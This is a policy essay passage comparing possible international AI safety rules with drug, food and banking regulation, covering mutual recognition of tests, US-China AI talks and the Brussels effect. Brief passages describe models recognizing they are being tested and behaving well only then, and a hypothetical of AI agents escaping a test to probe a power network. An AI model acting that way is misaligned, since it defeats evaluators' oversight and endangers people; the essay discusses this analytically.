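Whether or not ICH made drug tests stricter, it lets a company use one trial to apply for approval in the United States, Japan and the EU. Its common dossier gives regulators the evidence in one format. Its 1996 Good Clinical Practice guideline gives them a reason to trust trials they did not supervise, because it sets rules on volunteers' consent, independent ethical review, record-keeping and monitoring.

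Regulators sometimes doubt that a foreign drug trial applies at home, because the drug may work differently in people with different genes, diets or medical care. Under an ICH guideline from 1998, a regulator can accept the foreign data and ask for a "bridging study", a smaller local trial that checks the dose or the effect. The same approach would suit AI well. Thailand, for example, could accept an American evaluation of a chatbot's safeguards and add a shorter test in Thai.

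ICH has done less for newer treatments. A gene therapy maker must show that each batch has the intended biological effect, but regulators have not standardized how to validate the tests for this. Verma and Arora report that a single product may therefore need different potency tests for different jurisdictions. The shared dossier does not help much if regulators disagree about the experiments that go into it. Evaluating AI is probably more like testing gene therapies than testing tablets, because the methods are new and the product keeps changing.

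### Twenty-one years to trust an inspector

The United States and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The FDA had three years to judge whether each of the 15 countries then in the EU had an equivalent inspection system. In 1999, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in *Mutual Recognition Agreement* that the FDA had started planning late and had not yet identified the information it needed to make these judgments. The part of the agreement on drug factories never fully took effect.

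Two changes revived the U.S.-EU mutual recognition agreement. In 2012 Congress let the FDA share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them, and in 2014 the EU invited the FDA to watch its audits of national inspectorates. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes how FDA staff observed European auditors scoring each inspectorate on 78 indicators, then reviewed its inspection reports, training records and conflict-of-interest rules themselves. The FDA had to find an inspectorate "capable", but the inspectorate did not need the same procedures as the FDA.

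A new version of the agreement took effect on 1 November 2017 with a first group of countries, and the FDA added the others in batches. It recognized the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). That was four days before a deadline after which the agreement could have ended, RAPS reported. American and European inspectors use essentially the same manufacturing standards, so the two sides spent most of their effort building trust in each other's inspectors. The process took until May 2026 for veterinary medicines, and human vaccines remain outside the working arrangement.

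The agreement has worked since then. In fiscal year 2023, the FDA used European reports in place of almost 200 of its own inspections, up from about 100 in 2019, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). The FDA carried out 1,065 inspections itself that year. By contrast, a regulator without such an agreement once sent the FDA a three-page report with too little detail to use.

The FDA and the European regulators still reserve the right to inspect any factory, and each decides what to do about the findings. A European finding of non-compliance keeps a factory's products off the EU market, while an American warning letter is only advisory. Differences in law also leave gaps. The FDA regulates sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as drugs, but European regulators treat them as cosmetics, so there may be no European drug inspection to rely on. AI already has a similar gap, because California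 would have no safety report to offer Brussels on a model that falls between the European and Californian computing thresholds.

The safety benefits are less certain than the savings. In *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019), Mark Abdoo, then the FDA's associate commissioner for global policy, acknowledged that a committee of the US National Academies had found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work.

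### The weakest tester

Suppose four countries each test AI models before release. Three of them each catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, and the fourth, which has a small budget and little experience, catches one 60% of the time. If the countries recognize each other's tests, a developer needs one test instead of four, and the chance of catching a dangerous model is 90% or 60%, depending on which country runs the test.

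| Arrangement | Tests | Chance that a dangerous model enters a country with a strong tester | Chance that it enters the country with the weak tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country tests for itself | 4 | 10% | 40% |
| A strong tester tests for all | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| The weak tester tests for all | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| All four test, and one failure blocks the model everywhere | 4 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

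If a strong tester does the work, recognition saves money and protects the country that tests badly. But a developer that can choose its tester will be tempted to pick the weak one, and if it does, the danger to the other three countries quadruples. The country with the weak tester also loses, because it no longer hears about failures that the others would have found.

The last row shows how valuable duplicate tests can be. If the testers' mistakes are unrelated, all four miss the model only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04% of the time. But testers who share a method tend to miss the same things, so a common method would make that figure higher even if all four countries kept testing.

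The drug agreement limits this kind of shopping because a company cannot easily move its factory to get a different inspector, but an AI developer can give a tester on another continent access to a model in minutes. A recognition agreement for AI would therefore have to specify who tests what, perhaps by assigning each model to the institute in the developer's home country or letting the importing government choose from a list.

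It would also need something like the FDA's review of conflicts of interest. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the terms under which outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The letter calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment that depends on the findings.

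Similar questions apply to government testers. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported that the US testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. If European officials assessed the centre as the FDA assessed Slovakia's inspectorate, they would want to see those reports.

### What the AI institutes have done together

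The institutes that would have to recognize each other's AI tests already have a network. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed it in November 2024. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

Members have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 a larger group led by Singapore, Japan and Britain tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers nine languages other than English in detail, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. These language tests resemble the bridging studies that ICH allows,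 since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language.

In July 2025, members tested AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks by themselves, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The United States did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no published exercise in the 16 months since, although models change within weeks.

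The institutes ran these tests to improve their methods, and they have not promised to accept each other's results. The American position is guarded. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US centre, said in February 2026 that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The network has made some progress on reporting. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluators should state what they are measuring, describe their methods and give enough detail for others to repeat the work. They could not agree on how flexible a report template should be. This matters because a fixed template is what lets a drug company prepare most of its application once.

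Secrecy is a harder problem. A foreign government can judge a test of biological weapons knowledge better if it can see the questions, but publishing them could help terrorists or let developers train their models on the answers. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators withhold only the dangerous details. Governments that want to recognize each other's tests will need a confidential channel for those details, just as the FDA needed one for trade secrets before its agreement with Europe could work.

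### Shared reports and shared criteria

Companies can already reuse some paperwork. Under the G7 Hiroshima process's voluntary reporting framework, which the OECD runs, companies publish answers to a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks. The OECD launched a second version in May 2026. *Bridging frameworks* (Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the framework's questions touch on requirements in the EU's AI Act or code of practice, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly. That is about 46% of all the questions.

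A company that has documented its compliance with EU rules can reuse that evidence to answer many of the Hiroshima framework's questions, but it cannot meet an EU obligation by filing a Hiroshima report. The framework also records what companies say they do and includes no test that another government could recognize.

Governments have also mapped some of their frameworks onto each other. In 2023, Singapore and the United States published a table that matches Singapore's AI testing framework with NIST's guidance on managing AI risk, and Japan and the United States did something similar in 2024. These tables reduce the reading compliance officers have to do, but they do not oblige either government to accept the other's documents.

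The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts, plans to write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria an outside assessor can check. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot from a small company that built it on OpenAI's model and runs it on rented servers. With common criteria, assessors could examine the model, the servers and the chatbot once each, and the hospital could combine their findings. A hospital abroad could use the same evidence. Regulators would still need to be satisfied with who wrote the criteria, because assessors will examine OpenAI's models and OpenAI is one of the founders.

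### Would two testers get the same answer?

Recognition makes sense only if competent testers in different countries would get roughly the same results. The AI institutes acknowledge how hard this is in their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), which lists many reasons why results differ. Results depend on the wording of the prompt and how much reasoning the tester allows. Different companies may serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money. Even at the setting that should remove randomness, a model's answers can vary.

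The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 20% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate. A tester who allows ten, and counts the task as solved if any attempt works, will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful for judging the risk from a careless amateur, and the second for judging the risk from a patient, well-funded criminal.

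Chance adds more variation. The guidance suggests that testers tune their prompts on most of the questions and hold back 20–30%, so that the final score doesn't come from questions used for tuning. A benchmark of 200 questions leaves about 50 for that score. On 50 questions, a model that would get half right in the long run will usually score between 36% and 64%. Two governments testing the same model against a 50% limit could easily reach different decisions.

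Testers can manage much of this by keeping records. The institutes recommend keeping full logs of what the model received and produced, along with the model version, provider, code and settings. A foreign institute could then check the log without repeating the test, much as an inspector can check a chemical laboratory's archive. The July guidance is a reasonable first step towards a Good Laboratory Practice for AI.

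But it covers the easiest part of the work, giving a model questions and scoring the answers automatically. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model makes people more capable of harm, and measurements of how a model tends to behave. Governments worried about weapons or loss of control need those tests most. Members plan to cover agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

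A more basic problem is that a model, unlike a rat in a toxicology study, may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, could tell a test from a real conversation about 83% of the time when given one of each, compared with 92% for people. The institutes warn that a model may recognize a test without saying so, and that researchers do not yet know how to measure this. Carefully repeating the tests would not help, because a model that behaved well whenever it noticed a test could pass in all ten member countries, and the agreement between their results would make a false finding look reliable.

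These weaknesses affect reassuring results more than alarming ones. If British testers get a model to plan a working cyberattack, and the logs show that it did not cheat or find the answer online, the Japanese government has learned that the model can do this, whatever prompt the testers used. If the testers try and fail, the model may be harmless, or they may have given it poor tools or too few attempts, or it may have noticed that it was being tested. Countries could therefore agree to act on each other's alarming results well before they trust each other's reassuring ones. That would save developers little money at first, because each government would still want its own test before accepting that a model was safe.

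## The case against expecting, or wanting, one set of AI safety rules

Clubs, reference standards and mutual recognition all assume that countries want roughly similar rules. Some critics doubt that the United States and China ever will. A government that thinks of AI as a weapon may also keep an alarming test result to itself, leaving other countries unable to act on it. Other critics would not want a single rulebook even if the two countries could agree on one, because any mistake in it would then apply everywhere. Still others think the negotiations are a waste of effort, since companies that sell worldwide tend to follow the strictest large market anyway.

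### Rivalry and the talks between Washington and Beijing

The argument from rivalry starts with the founders of the existing bodies. ICH's founders came from the United States, Europe and Japan, and the Basel Committee's came from a group of rich countries that were nearly all allies. None of these countries feared that another would use safer drugs or sounder banks against it.

Governments fear falling behind their rivals in AI because they expect it to bring better cyberweapons and faster economic growth. If two rivals agree to limit the training of powerful models, the one that is behind has to accept staying behind. Without inspections, either side can cheat, but inspections would show each side what the other can do. On this argument, the United States and China will both refuse to agree, and rules that exclude them would leave out most of the leading developers.

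The two governments' dealings in late 2026 partly support this. In September, officials held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Trump then said he expected no AI guardrails to come from his Washington summit with President Xi Jinping and wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

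By the end of the visit, though, the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced both in *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

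The U.S. and Chinese governments have not said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and start probing a Chinese power company's network. If Washington sends no warning because its officials do not think the case qualifies, Beijing may mistake the accident for an attack.

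Each side had ideas for filling these gaps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A Chinese state-media account, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the two sides to work on common risk categories and rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and consequences for failing to report. It also called for more countries to have a say.

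There is little public information about the November round. On 17 November the governments still had not announced a date for it. Trump and Xi met two days later at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least some minimal guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 24 November an article by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the dialogue as due that month and argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

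They also disagree about where rules should come from. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's support for minimal guardrails fits his dislike of global rules if he means a few promises between two governments, but it is hard to see how that support leads to a world standard.

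Meanwhile the technology rivalry intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and took effect on the day the presidents met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

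That same week, the United States and eight partners were reported to have agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) attributed the news to the *Financial Times*. This is a different group of nine governments from the one that signed the Paris Declaration, which the United States did not join. The pact is a kind of club, but its purpose is to guard against China, so China could not join by adopting good safety rules.

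### Rivals who already share a rulebook

Rivals do sit together in all three of the older bodies. Codex had members on both sides of the Cold War, and communist Hungary began hosting its committee on methods of analysis and sampling in the early 1970s. China now hosts the Codex committees on food additives and pesticide residues, and American delegates attend both. China also stayed in ICH and the Basel Committee through years of trade war with the United States. But in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Bank for International Settlements suspended the Russian central bank's access to its meetings.

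The precedent applies to some AI rules better than others. American regulators want Chinese drug factories to be clean because Americans take the pills made there. Similarly, a model from either country that helps a terrorist design a virus endangers people in both, so each government gains if the other's developers test for this properly. But none of the three bodies has ever had to persuade a great power to hold back a technology that its generals wanted, which a limit on how capable a model may become would require.

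The Cold War offers closer precedents for such limits. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The next year they signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arms, even though Washington and its allies were embargoing sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Chip controls and safety agreements can therefore coexist. In November 2024, two years into the American chip controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

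Some analysts were encouraged by the September summit for similar reasons. It produced no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw its working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Rivalry is a good reason to doubt that Washington and Beijing will ever adopt the same full set of AI rules, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could agree on what counts as an incident, which the 1971 agreement defined for nuclear weapons in one sentence.

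### When every country makes the same mistake

Suppose the rivals did agree. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that uniform rules can make a disaster worse. The case concerns banks and runs roughly as follows:

1. Finance changes too quickly for regulators to know in advance which rule is best.
2. A common rule encourages banks everywhere to do similar business.
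3. If the rule contains an error, banks in many countries get into trouble at the same time, which is much worse than trouble in one country.
4. If every country has the same rule, nobody can compare it with an alternative and notice the error.

The second premise depends on Basel's risk weights. Under Basel I, a bank needed 4 of capital to hold 100 of home mortgages. It could also hold securities made from pools of mortgages, and for those with top credit ratings American regulators from 2001, and then Basel II, used a weight of 20%. The bank then needed only

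100 × 20% × 8% = 1.6.

With $4 of capital, a bank could hold $100 of home loans or $250 of securities backed by home loans. Banks in several countries found the securities attractive, and when American house prices fell, lenders in Düsseldorf and Zurich lost money on the same kind of asset as lenders in New York. Another example is Greek government bonds, which had a risk weight of zero. In 2012, private holders lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

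The weights' share of the blame is disputed. They gave banks an incentive to hold highly rated mortgage and similar securities, but Isil Erel, Taylor Nadauld and René Stulz found in 2014 that the typical American bank held only trivial amounts of them before the crisis. At some large banks, though, these holdings exceeded core capital.

Countries that added their own rules on top of Basel are better evidence for Romano. Canada capped its banks' total assets at about 20 times their capital, without adjusting for risk, and no Canadian bank failed in the crisis. Spain's central bank required capital against the off-balance-sheet vehicles that other European banks used to buy American mortgage securities, and Spanish banks mostly stayed out of that business, though a housing bust at home still ruined many of the savings banks. When the Basel Committee wrote its own cap on borrowing into Basel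 III, it knew the idea was workable partly because some countries had already tried it.

Romano's proposal would keep Basel, but a country that wanted to depart from the common rules could submit its plan to other regulators for review. Those regulators would monitor the results and could disallow a departure that made the whole system riskier.

The first premise is at least as plausible for AI as for banks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risks into tiers, and the company calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI improving itself. It also thinks monitoring a model after release may address manipulation better than testing it beforehand. If a leading developer is this unsure, a committee of governments is unlikely to pick the right test on its first attempt. And if every government used the same test, every developer would prepare its models for it,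 so a dangerous ability that the test missed would go undetected everywhere.

### Shopping for the weakest rule

The usual objection to letting countries set different rules is that companies will look for the country with the weakest ones. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International was legally based in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but did much of its business from London, and no supervisor had a view of the whole bank. Regulators closed it in 1991 after finding enormous fraud. Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma found in 2012 that banks more generally tended to move money to countries with lighter regulation.

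AI developers that sell to the public have less to gain from training in a permissive country, because the EU's rules apply to any model on the European market, wherever it was trained. But a company could still train a model in such a country and use it only internally. Because the model would have no outside customers, governments elsewhere would have little say over it.

Is it better to have one rule or many? Suppose five countries are choosing rules, and any rule has a 10% chance of containing a disastrous flaw. Suppose also that if the countries choose separately, their mistakes are unrelated.

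| | Chance that all five rules fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| One common rule | 10% | 10% |
| Five separate rules | 0.001% | 41% |

Separate rules are much safer for the world if the harm stays within one country. A bad rule on AI in hiring hurts job applicants in that country, and the other four can learn from the mistake. But a single failure that allowed an engineered pandemic would hurt every country. For harms like that, the second column applies, and separate rules quadruple the danger.

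The argument seems to me to depend on this point, which weighs against diversity in exactly the cases that frontier AI laws address. The exception is diversity above a common minimum. If all five countries apply the same minimum and some add further checks, as Illinois has done with its yearly audits, nobody's protection falls below that minimum, and the other countries can still learn from the additions what works.

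### Rules that travel without a treaty

Agreement may matter less if companies carry strict rules abroad by themselves. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described one version, which he named the California effect, in which a large market with strict rules leads other governments to tighten theirs. Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than other states. In 1977 Congress allowed other states to copy California's limits, and in 1990 it raised the national standard to roughly California's level. Carmakers that already built cleaner cars for California had less reason to resist, and some reason to want their competitors to bear the same cost.

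Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to regulate the world through its market. In its simplest form, companies adopt the EU's rule worldwide because one practice is cheaper than several, and no other government needs to act. Sometimes other governments then pass similar laws, often with those companies' support.

Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be too large for companies to abandon, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too. They must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as Europe's 450 million consumers, rather than to something that can, such as a bank or a factory. Finally, companies must find it difficult or expensive to treat one market differently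 from the rest.

A company has three choices, and an example shows how it picks one. Suppose it has revenue of 100 a year, 20 of it from Europe, and keeps 30% of revenue as profit, so leaving Europe would cost it 6 a year. Europe then introduces a safety rule that costs the company a percentage of the revenue the rule covers.

| Cost of the rule | Cost of a separate European version | Follow the rule everywhere | Run two versions | Leave Europe | Cheapest choice |
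|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 5 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 6 | Follow it everywhere |
| 5% | 2 | 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 | Run two versions |
| 10% | 6 | 10 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 6 | Leave Europe |

Only the behaviour in the first row produces a Brussels effect. Apple has behaved in the first two ways with the iPhone. When the EU required a common charging port, Apple changed the port worldwide, because a second hardware design is expensive. When the EU required Apple to allow rival app stores, it at first allowed them only in the EU, because software can check where a customer lives.

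### What AI companies have done

Some of a frontier developer's work, like the charging port, is done once for every market. Training a second model for Europe would be very expensive, and tests for dangerous abilities don't need to be repeated for each market. Safety paperwork can also be shared. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve both as the framework that California requires and as the public summary that the EU's code of practice asks for. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the figures for deaths and damage from California's definition of catastrophic risk. It also covers manipulation, which is on the European list of risks but not the Californian one, so Californians get a risk assessment that their own law does not require.

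The gains are modest, however. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and it keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, with its own definitions, for the most serious risks. The two laws have given the company one document to publish, but it is less clear that they have changed which models it releases.

Product features, like the app stores, can differ in Europe. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent outside the EU in July 2025 and brought it to the EU some weeks later. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open model from April 2025 that handles images as well as text, withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. Apple left the EU out when it introduced live translation through its earphones in September 2025. Where companies gave reasons, they mostly pointed to privacy or competition law, so these cases provide little evidence about the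 AI Act's safety rules. But they show that companies can and will give Europeans a different product, or the same one later.

Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of two models in June 2026 is evidence for convergence, because it suggests that the company could not quickly separate its users by nationality. One country's order changed what people everywhere could use, without a treaty or a vote.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that a Brussels effect was likely for parts of the AI Act, especially for large American companies whose systems the Act calls high-risk. This is the clearest forecast of a Brussels effect for AI, but it has not yet been tested, because the EU has since postponed the duties for those systems. A strict EU rule can spread abroad only if the EU keeps it, and the theory assumes that it will.

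The California effect has done better so far, since New York and Illinois both built on California's law within a year. State senator Jerry McNerney would like to extend the idea to China. He told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation may be slow, but California could go first, build trust and a framework, and let others follow.

Even a strong version of either effect would leave gaps. It would not reach a developer with no customers in the strict market, or a military that builds its own models. It would also spread only the rules in the strict law, and European law sets no common danger threshold. A company's worldwide policy is not binding either. If the EU or California weakened its law, OpenAI could rewrite its framework the following week, and a government such as Kenya's or Canada's that had come to rely on that framework would have no agreement to invoke.

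## How long agreement takes

A company can rewrite its safety framework in a week, but governments negotiating an agreement have to wait for one another. People often disagree about how long this takes because they are measuring different periods. A negotiator may count the years from a proposal to an agreed text, while a company may count the years until the text becomes a domestic rule. For AI, the most important period may be how long countries keep a text before revising it.

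### Medicines

ICH completed nearly 30 guidelines in its first decade, by its own count. Over the next two decades its output fell to fewer than two new guidelines a year, partly because its experts were by then also updating old ones. The founders had probably also settled the easier differences first.

ICH's guideline for clinical trials, Good Clinical Practice, went 20 years without revision. ICH released a draft in April 1995 and approved the final version in May 1996, according to the document history in ICH (2016). The FDA published it a year later. ICH first revised it in November 2016, when it added an addendum. By then, hospitals and drug companies had moved much of their record-keeping from paper to computers.

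E6(R3), a fuller rewrite of ICH's good clinical practice guideline, took longer than the original. ICH dates its reflection paper to 2018, and a working group finalized the concept paper in November 2019, according to RAPS's *ICH updates after Singapore assembly meeting*. The draft came out in May 2023, and ICH adopted the guideline in January 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH adopts E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practices*), five years and two months after the concept paper. National adoption was much quicker. The new version took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to HPRA's *Revised Good Clinical Practice Guideline ICH E6 (R3)* (2025), and FDA (2025) announced the American version in September.

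ICH took much longer to revise its advice on testing whether drugs cause cancer in rats. The concept paper appeared in May 2012, and ICH expected a draft in November 2016 and a final text a year later (Gaffney, 2013, *ICH Lays Out Roadmap for Exempting Certain Studies from Rodent Carcinogenicity Testing*). The draft appeared in May 2021 and the final text in August 2022 (Eglovitch, 2022, *ICH signs off on carcinogenicity testing addendum*), nearly five years late. The guideline it amended dated from 1997 (Pink Sheet, *ICH Finalizes Guide To Cutting Down On Rat Carcinogenicity Studies*), so the old advice had stood for 25 years.

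Gathering evidence took some of that time. ICH wanted companies to voluntarily supply data from rat studies of 50 compounds, and each study takes two years. Regulators who want to base a standard on good data may have to wait for that data.

ICH sometimes moves faster than it plans to, though. In 2022 one of its groups proposed starting a guideline on the use of computer models in drug development within three to four years and finishing it within ten (RAPS, 2022). ICH released a draft in November 2024.

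### Food

Codex takes 4.2 years on average to develop a standard, according to an FAO and WHO figure quoted in Wieck and Grant's *Codex in Motion*. Limits on pesticide residues and food additives take much less time. Codex had set more than 5,200 pesticide limits by 2018, and by then the work was routine. A company submits trial data, the expert panel evaluates it by an established method, and the Commission can skip the second round of comments.

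Codex can also move quickly after a food scare. In 2008, Chinese milk powder was found to contain melamine, an industrial chemical that producers had added to make watered-down milk seem richer in protein. Contaminated products reached 47 countries, and governments set their own limits, some at zero. Experts met that December, the Codex committee on contaminants took up their advice in March 2009, and the Commission adopted limits in July 2010.

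In a smaller dispute, the EU blocked Sri Lankan cinnamon shipments in 2004 because they contained sulphur dioxide. Codex adopted a limit in July 2006, and the EU aligned its import rules with it later that year.

Limits on cadmium in chocolate have been harder to agree on. Cocoa trees take up this toxic metal from the soil, and a Codex committee began work on limits in 2014. In 2019, most of the committee supported 0.3 milligrams per kilogram for chocolate with less than 30% cocoa solids, but the EU and Norway wanted 0.1 to protect children. The Codex Commission declined to adopt the 0.3 limit that year, partly because some African countries thought it too lax. Their exporters already met the EU's stricter rule, and a looser world standard would have helped their competitors. Codex also spent more than ten years on a general standard for processed cheese before abandoning it in 2017.

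The longest delay concerns the milk hormone that divided the Commission in 1995. Wieck and Grant found that its residue limits had been waiting at the final step since 1998. Further research was unlikely to end the delay, because JECFA had already judged the residues harmless and the opponents' objections were mostly about farming and consumer opinion. Wieck and Grant chose their cases for contrast, so the cases explain why some standards are slow but don't show how often delays occur.

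### Banks

Regulators agreed on Basel I in 18 months, counting from the joint US-UK proposal of January 1987, or in almost five years, counting from 1983, when Congress demanded an international agreement. Banks then had four and a half years to comply. The accord's first major revision came in January 1996, when the Basel Committee added a capital requirement to cover trading losses.

Basel II took five years, from the first proposal in June 1999 to the final text in June 2004. The Basel Committee published three rounds of proposals, and banks argued over how much the rules should rely on their own risk models. Many European banks began to apply the accord in 2007, and the American rule took effect in April 2008. By then the financial crisis had begun, and in July 2009 the Committee raised capital requirements for the kinds of trading that had lost money.

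The Basel Committee agreed on the main part of Basel III quickly, publishing proposals in December 2009 and the final text in December 2010. It postponed the harder question of how far a bank's capital could fall below the standard formula's figure when the bank's own model rated its loans as very safe. American officials wanted a high floor, but French and German officials resisted because their banks relied heavily on models and held many low-risk loans. The Committee proposed a floor in December 2014 and settled it in December 2017, at 72.5% of the standard formula's figure. Several large countries then missed the agreed starting date.

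The table puts these cases together. The national interval runs to the date when the rule took effect, or was supposed to.

| Text | Proposal to agreed text | Agreed text to national rule | Agreed text to first major revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICH clinical trials, 1996 | 13 months from the draft | 1 year (US) | 20 years |
| ICH clinical trials, 2025 | 5 years 2 months | 6 months (EU), 8 months (US) | None yet |
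| ICH rat cancer studies, 2022 | 10 years 3 months | 3 months (US) | None yet |
| Codex, average standard | 4.2 years | No deadline | Varies; pesticides come up for review after 15 years |
| Codex melamine limits, 2010 | 16 months | No deadline | 2 years |
| Codex milk hormone limits | Not agreed, on hold since 1998 | | |
| Basel I, 1988 | 18 months | 4½ years | 7½ years |
| Basel II, 2004 | 5 years | 2½ years (EU), nearly 4 (US) | 5 years |
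| Basel III, 2010 | 12 months | 2 years to start, 8 to full effect | 7 years |
| Basel III floor on models, 2017 | 3 years | 5 years, longer in several countries | None yet |

Drug regulators take a long time to agree on an ICH guideline but adopt it quickly, probably because the officials who write it also control the national guidance. Bank supervisors need years to put an agreement into effect, because banks have to raise capital and some countries must pass new laws.

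### Why some texts took one year and others ten

The Basel Committee took five years to write Basel II but one year to write the core of Basel III. Its membership had doubled in between, so size does not explain the faster agreement. Codex, which is much larger still, agreed on melamine limits in 16 months. Before both Basel III and the melamine limits, a disaster had just made delay embarrassing, and few governments wanted to defend the old position.

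A crisis speeds agreement most when the technical work is already done. When the Basel Committee wanted a cap on borrowing, it could look at Canada's existing one. The melamine experts needed only months because toxicologists already knew how to turn animal studies into a safe dose. By contrast, ICH had to gather the evidence for revising its guideline on rat studies after the revision had begun.

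Agreement can also come faster when a dominant party drafts the proposal. Basel I was quick partly because American and British regulators had already written a scheme, and the other countries negotiated changes to it.

Wide membership slows agreement most when members want different outcomes, since each extra member may bring another objection. In 2012 the Codex secretariat's papers listed the reasons members gave for delay, including fear of a WTO challenge to national rules that differed from the new standard, consumer opinion, and bans in national law.

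FDA tells its staff that a long delay by one country in publishing an ICH draft holds up the whole working group and can undermine goodwill.

### Europe's late AI standards

The best evidence on AI comes from the standards that support the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The work covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and by October 2026 one standard had appeared.

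EN 18286 tells companies how to run a quality management system for high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was three years and five months after the European Commission requested it. The Commission asked for a new text because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's, according to its *General FAQ*.

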